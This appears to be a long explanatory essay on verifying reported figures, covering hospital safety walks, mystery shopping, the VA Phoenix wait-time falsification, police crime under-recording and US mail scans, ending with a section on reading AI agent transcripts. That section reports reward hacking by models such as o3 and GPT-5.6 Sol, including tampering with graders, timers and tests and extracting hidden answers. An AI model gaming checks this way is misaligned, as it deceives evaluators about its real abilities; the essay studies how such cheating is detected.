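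Thomas and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the visits improve the attitudes of nurses who attend them. Nurses who had attended averaged 81.0, against 74.9 for nurses in the control units who had not. But the trial did not randomly assign individual nurses to attend. The visits took place only during the day, so the nurses who attended mostly worked day shifts, and some of the others may have stayed away because they were too busy or not interested. The comparison between whole units avoids this problem. It showed almost no difference, but the trial was small and could have missed a modest effect.

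Tucker and Singer cite three other studies with mixed results. In the first, only two of seven hospitals kept up the visits for three years. Those two reported better attitudes to safety, but the study did not report what happened at the five that stopped. In the second, at a veterans' hospital, attitudes worsened in two units that had visits and improved or stayed the same in two that did not. The third found no improvement, relative to controls, in hospitals that included such visits in a broader programme. *A checklist for patient safety rounds at the care pathway level* summarises a literature review of eight other studies. All eight reported some improvement in safety culture or staff perceptions, but none reported fewer safety risks or better results for patients.

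Much of this research is about conversation at least as much as observation. In the trial by Thomas and colleagues, executives met staff at a nurses' station or in a conference room and asked them questions. Disappointing results from such visits do not show that watching the work for an hour would also achieve little.

Visits have had a clearer effect on sales. *Motivating through Managing by Walking Around* (Casas-Arce, Martínez-Jerez and Moran, 2019) describes a Latin American bank whose new divisional manager visited 79 branches in a largely random order. The manager watched employees at work, chatted with them and usually held a meeting after closing time to stress how important their work was. Sales productivity rose by about 10% in the ten days after a visit, and the effect seemed to last at least a month.

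*Manager visits heighten workers' motivation, productivity* (2024), a Cornell University release about the later published version, reports that sales also rose just before a visit. The researchers attribute the gains to motivation, partly because branches that were already doing well gained the most, whereas monitoring or coaching should have helped weaker branches more. But the branches had up to a week's notice, so the early rise could also mean people were preparing to be watched. The Economist's *Why it's more important than ever for bosses to leave their desks* notes that the gains faded after some weeks and that part of the effect probably came from the manager being new.

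The bank experiment is also limited as evidence about detecting proxy failure, because its outcome was itself a proxy. Higher sales of credit cards and insurance do not show that customers were better served, and the branches were competing for prizes based on sales targets at the time.

Evidence on misconduct is more relevant, although it is indirect. Strategic Finance's *Corporate misconduct and manager visits* summarises a study of American companies from 2000 to 2017. The researchers could not observe visits, so they studied what happened when the journey from headquarters to a facility became at least two hours shorter. In 2006, for example, a new direct flight saved about two hours between Philadelphia and Portland, Oregon. Managers at a Philadelphia company could then visit its Portland site more easily, and the researchers compared that site with the company's sites elsewhere and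 with Portland sites owned by companies based in other cities.

After such a change, the average company recorded 23.4% fewer penalties for violations, most of which concerned workplace safety or the environment. This is consistent with visits helping managers find problems or deterring people from causing them, but the study cannot separate those two explanations, and regulators penalise only the violations they discover. The researchers had also considered that visits from headquarters might instead put staff under more pressure to cut corners. They mention Jack Welch, who made surprise visits to General Electric's facilities while the company had a policy of firing the lowest-performing 10% of its staff.

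### Senior time and unsolved problems

Casas-Arce and colleagues call top managers' time an extremely scarce resource. The divisional manager in their study needed 36 trips over four months to visit each of the 79 branches once. If the benefit of a visit lasts about a month, maintaining it at every branch would take 36 trips a month, which is more than one every working day.

Safety walks in hospitals also cover little of the work. *Patient Safety Policy in Long-Term Care* describes the original format, in which senior executives go out for about an hour a week with the patient safety manager, a quality director, pharmacists and a research assistant. One such team would reach each unit about twice a year in a hospital with 23 units, like the one Thomas and colleagues studied. It would see only an hour of work each time, normally in the daytime, so it could easily miss problems that occur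 at night.

Junior managers could do more of the walking, but they have less power to pay for equipment or make another department change its ways. In the hospital trial, ratings improved more where senior managers were responsible for getting problems solved. Ratings did not improve more where senior managers had made more visits, and if anything those areas did slightly worse. Junior managers might therefore be able to do most of the looking while senior managers make sure the problems get solved, although Tucker and Singer did not test this arrangement.

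The time needed to fix problems can limit managers more than the time needed to find them. Four managers who each watch for up to two hours spend at most eight hours in a work area, but dealing with what they find takes months. At the trial's average rates, each round leaves eight problems per work area unaddressed. After five rounds at the same rates, a hospital would have 40 problems in every area that staff had reported and knew were unsolved.

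In Relias Media's *Popularity of safety walks surges*, Singer warns that leaders who ask about problems and then do nothing "create a negative spiral around safety culture", and advises hospitals to do something else if they are not fully committed. In Harvard School of Public Health's *'Management by Walking Around' programs in hospitals may do more harm* (2014), Tucker similarly would rather organisations acted on problems they already know about than collected large numbers of safety reports they cannot act on.

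That advice makes sense when the aim is to improve working conditions, and a hospital can start with whatever it can fix within a month. It is less suitable for a manager checking whether the reported figures are true. A false figure is worth discovering even if nobody can fix the underlying problem soon, because people will otherwise keep basing decisions on it. False figures may also be among the hardest problems to fix. At the factory Shams describes, the company had to suspend performance bonuses, investigate its own staff, restrict access to the machines' data and build a new system for recording production.

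## Mystery shoppers, unannounced visits and re-checked records

In the bank study, branches had up to a week's notice of the new manager's visits, and sales began to rise before the manager arrived. To see ordinary work, an inspector has to keep people from preparing. Mystery shoppers do this by posing as customers, and other inspectors do it by visiting unannounced. Auditors can also re-check old records of work that people finished before they knew anyone would look at it.

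### Covert customers

The organiser of a mystery-shopping programme first turns the standard of service into questions with observable answers, such as whether the receptionist gave a name. The shopper learns a script that covers who they are pretending to be, what they want and what to say if the conversation goes unexpectedly. Afterwards, the shopper answers the questions on a form before forgetting the details, and someone converts the answers into a score.

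Relias Media's *The cloak and dagger world of mystery shopping* describes a trial of mystery shopping at 24 clinics of Penn State Geisinger, a large American health system. Randy Hutchison, the administrator in charge of customer service, wanted a concrete measure of how staff answered the phone, because everyone thinks they are polite but people define politeness differently. No complaint had prompted the trial. The shoppers who phoned found that staff at one clinic said "good morning" on only 20% of calls.

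Staff thought the first round of calls was sneaky and wanted to be told in advance. After the second round, they said they could spot the shoppers, but according to Hutchison their guesses were always wrong. The method needs shoppers to go unrecognised, because staff will show only their best behaviour to a shopper they recognise.

One consultancy charged about $200 per clinic, apparently in the 1990s, for a report and a series of calls over three weeks. Its president, Preston Ribnick, calls telephone manners a "bellwether of performance", but Ribnick also sells training to clinics that do badly. A greeting is easy to score, but it is another proxy, and patients probably care more about getting an appointment.

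The main source of error is the shopper. Gurney complains in *When mystery shopping goes bad* that the industry has no generally accepted way to select, train or certify shoppers, so data quality can vary between shoppers in a single study. Long questionnaires make this worse by giving shoppers more to remember, and unrealistic scenarios make staff more likely to notice them. Gurney runs a firm that advises companies on customer service and so has a reason to criticise cheaper suppliers, but it is easy to check whether a score depends partly on the scorer by having two people score the same recorded call.

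Only an expert can judge the results of some services. In 2013, Britain's financial regulator published the results of sending mystery shoppers to banks for investment advice. Most of the advice was acceptable, but in a substantial minority of cases the adviser either recommended something unsuitable or had not asked enough questions to know what was suitable. A satisfaction survey could easily miss this problem, because a real customer might enjoy the meeting and still leave with an unsuitable investment.

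Medicine has a more exacting version of the method, called the standardised patient. This is a person trained to present the same illness, with the same history and answers, to one clinician after another. Because the researchers chose the case, they know what a competent clinician should ask and prescribe. Differences between clinicians also cannot be due to some having sicker patients.

Jishnu Das and colleagues have used standardised patients in India to separate what clinicians know from what they do. They describe a case to a clinician and ask how the clinician would handle it. They also send the same clinician a standardised patient presenting the same illness. Clinicians tend to do less for the patient than they said they would, and this difference is called the know-do gap. An examination would miss it because it tests only knowledge. However, standardised patients can present only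 illnesses that a healthy person can describe convincingly and that do not lead to risky tests or treatment. They also mostly test first visits, since the clinician has never met them.

Secret-shopper calls are a cheaper way to test access to care. American health insurers publish lists of doctors their members can see, and a long list suggests that care is easy to get. To test a list, a caller picks doctors from it at random, poses as a new patient with that insurance and asks for the first available appointment. When a federal inspector general and Senate staff checked such lists, they found that many listings did not lead to an appointment, for example because the doctor had moved or was not taking new patients. In 2024, the federal government issued a rule requiring states to arrange yearly secret-shopper surveys of the private plans in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people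 on low incomes, and gave states several years to start.

The result of a mystery-shopper phone survey depends heavily on how the researchers treat unanswered calls. Suppose callers try 100 listed offices, and 50 offer an appointment, 30 cannot and 20 never answer. The share of usable listings is 50% if unanswered calls count as failures, but it could be as high as 70% if all 20 of those offices would have offered an appointment. Calling back at different times narrows the range, but each extra attempt adds to the cost.

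### Arriving without notice

To measure absence, researchers draw a random sample of schools or clinics and get a list of the people who should be working there. They visit unannounced and look for each person on the list. They don't rely on the attendance register, because the staff fill it in themselves.

In 2006, Chaudhury and colleagues published a study of this kind covering primary schools and clinics in several low- and middle-income countries. Teachers were often absent, and health workers even more often. Some of the missing people were ill, on approved leave or working elsewhere, so the absence rate measures how often the public goes without a service rather than how many workers are cheating.

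One visit can show how many staff are missing on a typical day, but not whether the same people are always missing. Suppose a visit finds 20% of staff missing. If a fifth of the staff never come to work, a second surprise visit will find the same 20% missing, but if everyone skips one day in five at random, only about 4% will be missing both times. Chaudhury and colleagues found that absence was widespread, not mainly due to a few people who never appeared.

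Investigators also use surprise to protect evidence. When the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) looked into false waiting times in 2014, teams arrived at VA hospitals and clinics without notice. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014) explains that this reduced the risk that staff would destroy evidence, change data or rehearse their answers. By late May, the office had work under way or scheduled at 42 sites.

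Visits use a lot of staff time. In 2014, Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC) examined how all 43 police forces in England and Wales recorded crime. It sent up to six inspectors to each force for three days to make unannounced visits to police stations and interview at least 30 people (*Crime Recording*, 2014). That is up to 774 inspector-days, or about three and a half working years, not counting the time spent checking crime records.

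### Waiting times in Phoenix

The VA runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans. In 2013, it aimed to see patients within 14 days, and the results counted towards managers' awards and pay rises. At its Phoenix hospital and clinics, the recorded waits were far shorter than the real ones.

For new patients, the recorded wait began when a clerk created the appointment, not when the patient asked for one. If a request went unprocessed for three months and a clerk then booked a slot ten days ahead, the recorded wait was ten days. For existing patients, the wait began on the date the patient or doctor wanted the appointment. Many clerks looked up the next free slot and entered that as the desired date, so the recorded wait was zero. In the financial year 2013, Phoenix recorded no wait for 66% of existing patients' primary care appointments.

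To find the real waits, auditors randomly sampled 226 new patients' first primary care appointments from that year and searched the records for the earliest sign that each patient had wanted care. According to the VA's data, these patients had waited 24 days on average, and 43% had waited more than 14 days. The auditors found an average wait of 115 days, with 84% waiting more than 14. Both averages are for the same 226 people, so an unlucky sample cannot explain the difference. At least a quarter of them had received some care in Phoenix, such as in the emergency department.

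The VA Office of Inspector General's final report, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), compares similar samples with what the Phoenix director, Sharon Helman, claimed in a self-assessment.

| Measure | Claimed | Estimated from records | Margin of error | Appointments checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care patients seen within 7 days of the date they wanted, June–August 2013 | 86% | 59% | ±9 points | 80 |
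| New patients seen within 14 days, August 2013 | 50% | 16% | ±8 points | 107 |

The samples were small, but the gaps were so large that the auditors did not need more precision. The estimates also favored Phoenix, because they covered only patients who had eventually been seen. In April 2014, about 1,400 veterans were on the official electronic waiting list for primary care. The auditors found more than 3,500 others who were waiting but not on the list.

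A second measure had improved for similar reasons. Helman's goal was for every primary care doctor's third-next available appointment to be at most seven days away. Health systems often use the third free slot rather than the first because a cancellation can open up one or two slots even when a doctor is heavily booked. Between October 2012 and August 2013, the average for new patients fell from 231 days to about 12. Part of the drop came from cancelling appointments more than 90 days away and giving those patients earlier ones. Much of the rest came after Phoenix started using the electronic waiting list in primary care and clerks held back requests instead of booking them. When the average reached 12 days, about 1,200 veterans were waiting on the list to be booked.

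The main whistleblowers who prompted the review were Samuel Foote, a retired Phoenix doctor, and Katherine Mitchell, who ran a clinic there for veterans of recent wars. The inspector general's office began work in December 2013 after its hotline received allegations, and expanded the review after a congressional hearing the following April.

Other employees had noticed the problem earlier by comparing individual patients' waits with the figures. In June 2013, an administrative assistant saw a wall chart showing an average wait of 36.8 days for new patients, although one veteran had been waiting for more than 60. A single long wait is compatible with that average, and the assistant admitted having little more than one example. Still, the assistant suggested that someone check the method before the director reported the figures elsewhere. In July, a program analyst objected to calling the results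 a success when patients waited 6 to 20 weeks before anyone created their appointment.

Earlier inspections had also found the problem, but they did not end it, as in the hospitals with management walks. The inspector general had issued 18 reports on VA scheduling and waiting times since 2005, and in 2008 found that some Phoenix staff were still altering appointments to hide waits of more than 30 days. Regional managers found in 2012 and 2013 that Phoenix was breaking the scheduling rules.

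Re-checking the appointments showed how wrong the figures were, but the auditors had to interview staff to learn why. Of 79 employees involved in scheduling, 30 said they had used the wrong desired date, and 11 said they had "fixed" waits of more than 14 days or been told to do so. Some clerks may not have known the rules, since only about 53% of those in primary care had completed the required training. But others told the auditors they had manipulated dates because of pressure to meet the goals.

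Auditors who re-check records can find only what someone wrote down and kept. Phoenix staff had destroyed printouts of patients' phone requests after dealing with them, so the auditors could not identify those patients or confirm that each had been offered an appointment. If a patient's first request left no record, the auditors would also have measured the wait from a later date and underestimated it. The scheduling system could log some changes to its data, but that function was switched off.

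Records were also weak evidence about the most serious allegation, that 40 veterans had died while waiting. The inspector general's team examined the records of 3,409 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died. The team could not establish that the delays had caused the deaths.

### Crimes that the police did not record

A police force can lower its crime figures by preventing crimes or by failing to record them. In England and Wales, officers must record a crime if, based on the victim's account, it probably happened, unless there is credible evidence to the contrary.

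Much of the pressure for an investigation came from James Patrick, a constable in London's Metropolitan Police. Patrick took his concerns to his member of parliament, Bernard Jenkin, who chaired the Public Administration Select Committee. Jenkin later told the committee that the evidence session came about because Patrick was his constituent. The Justice Gap quotes the committee as saying that Patrick's disclosures were "instrumental in prompting this inquiry". UK Parliament's *Why we can’t rely on police recorded crime statistics* (2014) reports that the committee found strong evidence of under-recording, particularly of sexual crimes. In January 2014, the UK Statistics Authority stopped designating police crime figures as National Statistics because of doubts about the underlying data.

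HMIC's inspection measured the problem nationally. Each force handed over its incident log for the 12 months to October 2013. HMIC announced the inspection after that period had ended, so no force could improve its recording in response. HMIC sampled randomly within each of six types of crime. It took extra cases of rare types, such as robbery and sexual offences, and then gave those cases less weight.

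Call handlers give an incident one code when they open it and another when they close it. HMIC sampled by opening code because a sample based on closing codes would miss a call that a handler opened as a burglary and later wrongly closed as a suspicious incident. Its auditors, who had taken a three-day course on the rules, listened to calls and decided whether the police should have recorded a crime. An expert from outside the audit team reviewed the results, and forces could dispute individual decisions.

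The police should have recorded 6,880 crimes in the sample but failed to record 19% of them, with a margin of error of two percentage points. That amounts to more than 800,000 unrecorded crimes a year. The unrecorded share was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. HMIC also reviewed 3,246 crime records that forces had later cancelled, and judged that 664 of the cancellations were wrong, including more than 200 for reports of rape.

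A separate source, the Crime Survey for England and Wales, gave almost the same result. It asks people whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. For comparable types of crime, police records in 2013/14 contained about 81% of what people said they had reported. The share was above 90% in 2004, after new rules and regular outside audits began, but had fallen to about 70% by 2012/13. HMIC thinks the end of the audits in 2007 probably contributed to the fall, although performance targets were also putting pressure on recording in those years.

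HMIC looked for dishonesty and found little hard evidence. More than 17,000 police officers and staff answered its online survey, and many made allegations, but nobody came forward with firm proof. HMIC blamed the recording failures mainly on poor supervision and ignorance of the rules, although several forces accepted that pressure to perform had distorted recording in the past. The parliamentary committee went further and called the evidence that targets distort recording incontrovertible. HMIC was not neutral, since it acknowledges that it had once strongly promoted the target culture. But both conclusions can be true, because targets can make officers less careful about recording crimes without anyone giving an order that an inspector could find. A missing record also looks the same whether an officer left it out by mistake or on purpose.

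The audit covered only the routes through which 92% of recorded crime arrived, mainly phone calls to control rooms and recording centres. A small check of other routes, such as reports to specialist units, suggested that recording there was worse, so the true national shortfall may have been larger than 19%. HMIC also lacked the resources to look closely for crimes among incidents that the police had logged as antisocial behaviour. In 2021–25, its successor examined one category of these incidents, those aimed at particular people, and found that forces had recorded only 51.9% of the crimes in them.

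Recording has since improved a great deal. HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?*, from the same inspectorate under its newer name, estimates that forces recorded 94.8% of reported crime in 2023–25, leaving about 285,000 crimes unrecorded in a year. Repeated inspection may have helped, but HMICFRS attributes part of the improvement to changes in the rules over the period. The later audits also found that about 2.3% of recorded crimes should not have been recorded, sometimes because staff had logged them just in case.

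Checking a record takes less work than a visit, but it still takes time. Some of the calls lasted two minutes and others more than 45. HMIC reviewed 10,267 reports of crime. If each took 20 minutes, the reviews would have taken about 3,400 hours, or two working years, not counting any second reviews or disputes.

### Missing scans in the US mail

The US Postal Service publishes the share of mail it delivers on time. Machines scan barcoded letters as they pass through sorting centres, but people have to scan samples at the beginning and end of the journey. When a carrier approaches a selected address, a handheld scanner prompts them to scan the mail for it, which records when the letters arrived.

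The USPS Office of Inspector General audited this system on its own initiative, without a whistleblower or particular complaint. Its report, *Accuracy of Reported Service Performance* (2024), found that the sampling plan was reasonable and that the system calculated scores correctly from the data it had. The weakness was missing data, since 51% of the 65.6 million requests for delivery scans in the financial year 2023 produced none.

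| What happened to the request | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Carrier scanned all or some of the mail | 48.9% |
| Carrier had already passed the address | 20.3% |
| No mail to scan | 9.4% |
| Scanner never alerted the carrier | 8.0% |
| Mail expected, but no scans | 7.3% |
| Carrier denied or ignored the request | 5.2% |
| Other | 0.9% |

The Postal Service nevertheless met its target of completing 80% of requests, because it left out several kinds of missed scan, including requests that arrived after the carrier had passed the address, that the carrier denied, or that never reached the carrier. If "no mail to scan" counts as a completed request, carriers completed 87% of the requests that the Postal Service included, but only 58% of all requests. Leaving out requests that never arrived is fair when judging carriers, who could not have responded to them, but the deliveries are still missing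 from the data.

Missing scans can distort the published score if late or overstretched routes miss more of them. If carriers miss them at random, the remaining deliveries still represent the whole. Suppose half the mail travels on routes that scan reliably and deliver 95% on time, and the other half on routes that never scan and deliver 85% on time. The published score would be 95%, but the true figure would be 90%. In reality, carriers on about 10% of routes failed to complete more than half of their scan requests because they said they had passed the address, or denied or ignored the request. Neither the inspector general nor the Postal Service could determine how much the gaps affected the overall score.

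The auditors analysed the scan records rather than following letters through the post, so they found a weakness in the measurement but did not show that mail was later than reported. A test with letters posted by outsiders could have measured the error directly. Until 2019, an outside company ran the system that produced the official score for first-class mail, using a sample of about 563,000 items. The internal system that replaced it samples more than 30 million items at collection and delivery, but a larger sample does not correct for missing routes.

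The audit also found misleading claims about packages. The Postal Service had announced that 99.9% of packages arrived in an average of less than three days. The figure was actually the share of delivery addresses where the average was below three days, so many individual packages could have taken longer. It also included packages that large companies dropped off at the local delivery office for same-day delivery, which are of little use in judging how long a parcel takes to cross the country. The Postal Service defended including them by saying that its competitors report similarly.

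### What local answers cost

Each visit, call or re-checked record adds to the cost, but a national estimate does not need many. The cost rises quickly when managers want a reliable estimate for each branch, police force or town, because each needs its own sample.

Suppose a chain has 100 similar shops whose staff greet 80% of customers. One mystery visit to each shop would estimate the chain's overall rate to within about eight percentage points. But one visit is almost useless for judging an individual shop, since a typical shop would fail it one time in five. If the company ranked its shops after one or two visits each, the ranking would mostly reflect luck. Estimating every shop's rate to within five points would take about 250 visits to each, or 25,000 in total. At $50 a visit, that would raise the cost from $5,000 to $1.25 million.

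HMIC faced the same choice in 2014. Its sample averaged 160 crimes per force. Even a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, and HMIC's weighting made its results less precise. It concluded that reliable samples for all 43 forces would cost too much, and gave a precise figure only for the country as a whole. The year before, in a separate inspection requested by Kent's police commissioner, it had sampled enough crimes to estimate that the Kent force missed about one in ten, give or take five percentage points.

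From 2016 to 2020, the inspectorate paid for larger samples in every force, which revealed differences that a national figure had hidden. In the 2021–25 audits, the share of crime recorded still ranged from 86.4% in the worst force to 98.1% in the best. To spread the work, inspectors return to each force only every three to five years, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we found*. A force's crime recording could therefore get worse for some time before the next audit found the decline.

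The Postal Service publishes scores for 50 districts. A customer in Plentywood, Montana, sees the same score as one in Portland, Oregon, more than 1,100 miles away. The Postal Service estimated that scoring every five-digit postal code would require 445 million scans of marketing mail a year instead of 35 million. The inspector general suggested scoring 915 areas, between postal codes and districts in size, and thought existing samples might be big enough for marketing and first-class mail. For lower-volume mail, the Postal Service would have to accept a wider margin of error than its usual one percentage point, but a less precise local score would probably be more useful to someone in Plentywood than a precise one that includes Portland.

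## Reading AI transcripts by hand

Early reinforcement learning agents often played video games, so people could inspect their behaviour by watching them play. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course, though most people would say the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016).

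The trained agent scored on average 20% higher than human players, without finishing the course. It had found a lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, timing its turns to knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Along the way it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Anyone who watched the video could see that the boat was not racing, though the score alone suggested that it raced better than any human.

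The scoring worked correctly, but the score was a poor goal. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward, which helps an agent learn by rewarding it for steps along the way. Such a reward can change which strategy is best unless it is "potential-based". In its simplest form, a potential-based reward gives points for moving to a better position and takes away the same number for moving back, so a boat that circles to where it started gains nothing.

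### How to read a run

A language-model agent leaves text and code instead of a video, which makes cheating harder to spot. The reader starts with the task instructions and the grader, to learn what the model was supposed to do and what would earn a high score. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a run in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The grader worked out the correct answer, compared it with the output of o3's program and timed the program. A reader who knows this can watch for anything that touches the stored answer or the timer.

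The reader then follows the model's actions and their results in order, looking for the point where the model changes its approach. A model might spend fifty steps speeding up its calculation and then start investigating how the timer works. The messages just before the change may explain it, for example by showing that the honest approach had stalled. Opening the grader's code is less revealing and not necessarily suspicious, because some tasks show it to the model.

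Next, the reader examines the final submission, not just the model's description of it. o3's program searched through the functions that were running, found the answer the grader had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the program appeared to take almost no time.

Finally, the reader decides whether the work deserved its score. It helps to ask whether a different grader would have scored it the same way. According to the comments in o3's code, the program would do a real calculation whenever it could not find the grader's answer. Someone who ran it without that grader might have got correct results and noticed only that it was much slower than its score implied.

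### Labels and hard cases

METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task disallows. METR's 2025 examples include changing the tests or scoring code and obtaining an existing answer. In one run, o3 redefined equality so that any comparison with the correct answer would succeed. In another, it replaced the grader's evaluation function with one that always reported success.

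A reader needs to record separately whether the model tried to cheat and whether the attempt raised its score. They also need a separate label for honest failures caused by a faulty task.

Unusual but legitimate solutions are harder to label. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts numbers quickly, and every test happens to use whole numbers below 1,000. A program can sort such numbers very fast by counting how often each one occurs. This is good engineering if the instructions specify whole numbers in that range, but if the program is supposed to sort any numbers, it is a shortcut that works only on the tests. The reader has to know both the instructions and something about sorting to tell the difference.

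Sometimes the model's intention is unclear. One of METR's tasks allowed only a small set of operations from a programming library, and models often used forbidden ones, which the grader did not always catch. The models might have learned that this raised their scores, or forgotten the instruction. METR left this task out of its count of reward hacking. On another task, agents wrongly assumed that they had been given the answers to some programming problems and wrote code to read the answers. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit learned in training, but acknowledged that it is debatable whether looking for answers that do not exist is cheating.

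Asking the model can help show whether it knew what the user wanted. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans to cheat followed the user's intentions, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions did follow them. On one task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. Even when the instructions presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. This makes it less plausible that o3 simply misunderstood the task, although METR notes that o3 may have recognised the scenario as artificial.

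### How unusual scores led to the transcripts

METR found many of these cases by reading runs with abnormally high scores. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, its staff found reward hacking this way in three groups of tasks. They then read every o3 run in those groups and found far more examples, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced unusual scores.

High scores didn't help find suspicious runs on HCAST, a larger set of mostly software tasks, because many of the tasks are graded only pass or fail. METR had another language model flag suspicious runs, and people reviewed them. Searching by score and by model both raised many false alarms, so METR used these methods only to choose which runs people would read.

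METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's HCAST runs and about 30% of its RE-Bench runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. At those rates, a reader would need to read about 430 random HCAST runs for a 95% chance of seeing a case, but only nine from RE-Bench. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring function there. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different agent software, which might explain some of the difference.

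These figures are probably too low. METR compared its two search methods on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The search for high scores found three cases and the language model found four, with two cases in common. Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of animal populations. If the two methods found cases independently, the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five METR knew about. The estimate is rough because the numbers are tiny, and the true total could be higher because an exploit subtle enough to escape one method may well escape the other.

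METR could not normally see o3's chain of thought, so it arranged a small test in which OpenAI ran METR's automated classifier on 2,752 of METR's past queries and shared the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 random ones from the rest. METR's reviewers confirmed that the flagged cases contained reasoning about reward hacking, which they could follow although it was terse and often not in full sentences. Ten random cases are too few to show how much the classifier missed. Even if none of the ten had contained reward hacking, up to about a quarter of the rest could have.

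METR knows of only one case where a person doing its tasks cheated in these ways, even though people earned more for better scores. They had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did so.

Other researchers have noticed cheating when looking at finished work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that a team at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, first noticed cheating in agents' attempts at freelance jobs. An agent might, for example, use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. The picture alone could fool a client, but a transcript would show which tool the agent had used.

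### What a time horizon measures

By 2026, cheating was common enough to undermine one of METR's best-known measurements, the time horizon. To calculate it, METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually from the times of people who completed it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model would succeed half the time. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can complete, not how long it can work alone, and agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people.

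METR runs a model six times on each task, which makes about 1,000 runs in all, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

odds of success = (h / t)^k

Here, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are 1, which is a 50% chance. The fit estimates h and k together, so a few results on long tasks can change both.

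Suppose a model passes 90% of its one-hour tasks, which is odds of 9 to 1. It also tries five 16-hour tasks once each, solving two honestly, failing one honestly and cheating on two. With only two task lengths, the curve can match both success rates exactly.

| How the two cheating runs count | Passes at 16 hours | Odds at 16 hours | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 2 of 5 | 0.67 | 10 hours |
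| Left out | 2 of 3 | 2 | 57 hours |
| As successes | 4 of 5 | 4 | 1,800 hours |

The one-hour results are the same in every row. In the last row, the model does almost as well at 16 hours as at one hour, so the curve falls to 50% only far beyond the longest task.

METR's curve is steadier than this one because its data cover many task lengths, but few of the tasks were long. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

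A few results can also lower the estimate. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. The model solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

Even without cheating, the estimates are imprecise. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The rate of progress across many models is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried several ways of allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in each. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move individual horizons by a factor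 of 2.3 in either direction.

### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on this set of tasks, with access to the model's raw chain of thought. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

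METR usually has several people review runs flagged by models, keyword searches or staff, and it counts cheating attempts as failures. For Sol, it calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How cheating attempts count | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

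Each way of scoring the cheating runs has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the same tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for skills the tasks were not meant to measure. Leaving out those runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, more than five working years.

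METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's abilities. The usual method's result, taken at face value, would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research.

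The evaluation was less independent than an outside audit should ideally be, because METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to review and approve the text. The review did not change METR's conclusions or tone, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

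METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a later model seemed to misbehave much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

Newer models cheat less on at least one test. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan, an AI security company, found reward hacking rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 across 25 scenarios. But rates depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 also had a rate of 4.1% on Gray Swan's test, but 11% on CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety's test. METR also warns that a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a rate from one set of tasks may not carry over to another.

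### Code that passes its tests

A model can pass every test without cheating and still produce work that nobody would use. METR (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The tasks had taken people an average of 1.3 hours each. The model could not see the tests used to grade its code, and it passed them in 38% of its runs.

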